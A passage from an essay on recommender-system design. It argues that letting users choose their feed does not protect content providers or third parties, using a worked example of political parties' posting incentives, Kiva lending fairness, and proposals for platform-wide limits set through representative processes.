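A chronological feed of followed accounts redistributes exposure among providers. Someone who follows a news outlet that posts 40 times a day and a friend who posts once will see 40 posts from the outlet for each one from the friend. This gives providers a reason to post more often. Accounts with many followers keep their audience, but a new musician with none can reach listeners only if they search for the music or someone they follow shares it. Listeners who opt out of recommendations may be satisfied, but the musician has no setting that would help reach them.

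SCIMEX's *EXPERT REACTION* (2026), a collection of responses to the Australian proposal, also notes that choosing a feed gives people no say over who is shown their own posts. Someone could choose the calmest available feed and still have the platform push their remark about a school closure to thousands of angry strangers.

Choice can even leave a provider's incentives almost unchanged. Suppose a political party compares an attack on its opponents with a post about policy. On the engagement-based feed, the attack reaches 40 percent of its followers and the policy post reaches 10 percent. On the chronological feed, each reaches 15 percent. If a share c of followers has switched to the chronological feed, then

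reach of attack = 0.40 × (1 − c) + 0.15 × c

reach of policy post = 0.10 × (1 − c) + 0.15 × c.

When a fifth of followers have switched, the attack reaches 35 percent and the policy post 11 percent. The gap is 0.30 × (1 − c), where c is the share who have switched, so it shrinks as more people switch but disappears only when everyone has. Attacks may also hurt the party, for example by losing it the goodwill of moderate supporters. If the party considers that harm equal to losing 10 percentage points of reach, it will stop attacking once more than two thirds of its followers have switched. Until then, parties will keep tailoring their campaigns to the engagement-based feed, which also affects people who have left it.

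The same difficulty arises on Kiva. A lender who turns off a fairness feature and sees only loans from a favourite region gets what they asked for. But if most lenders do this, borrowers elsewhere wait longer for funding without having had a say. Sonboli and colleagues' interviewees wanted lenders to be able to choose between fair and purely personal recommendations, which would let lenders decide how much fairness borrowers get.

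One answer is that consumers' choices have always affected producers. Nobody expects a say in where a stranger eats, and musicians have no right to an audience. This is a good argument against guaranteeing any particular provider an outcome, but it is weaker when the platform controls which providers people can find, because consumers can't choose a song or a borrower they never see. It also doesn't apply to harms such as harassment or a more hostile election campaign, which affect people who took no part in any transaction.

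Platforms and legislators can let users make some choices and set limits on others. Users could control topics, sources, the order of posts and how much the system learns from their behaviour. Limits that protect other people would apply whatever settings a user had, much as all Aftenposten readers see the same four articles above their personal recommendations. Setting those limits needs a process that includes the people they protect. A settings menu excludes anyone who doesn't use the platform. A representative panel or a regulator could include them, and so could polls like those of the Dutch public broadcaster if they reached people outside its audience.
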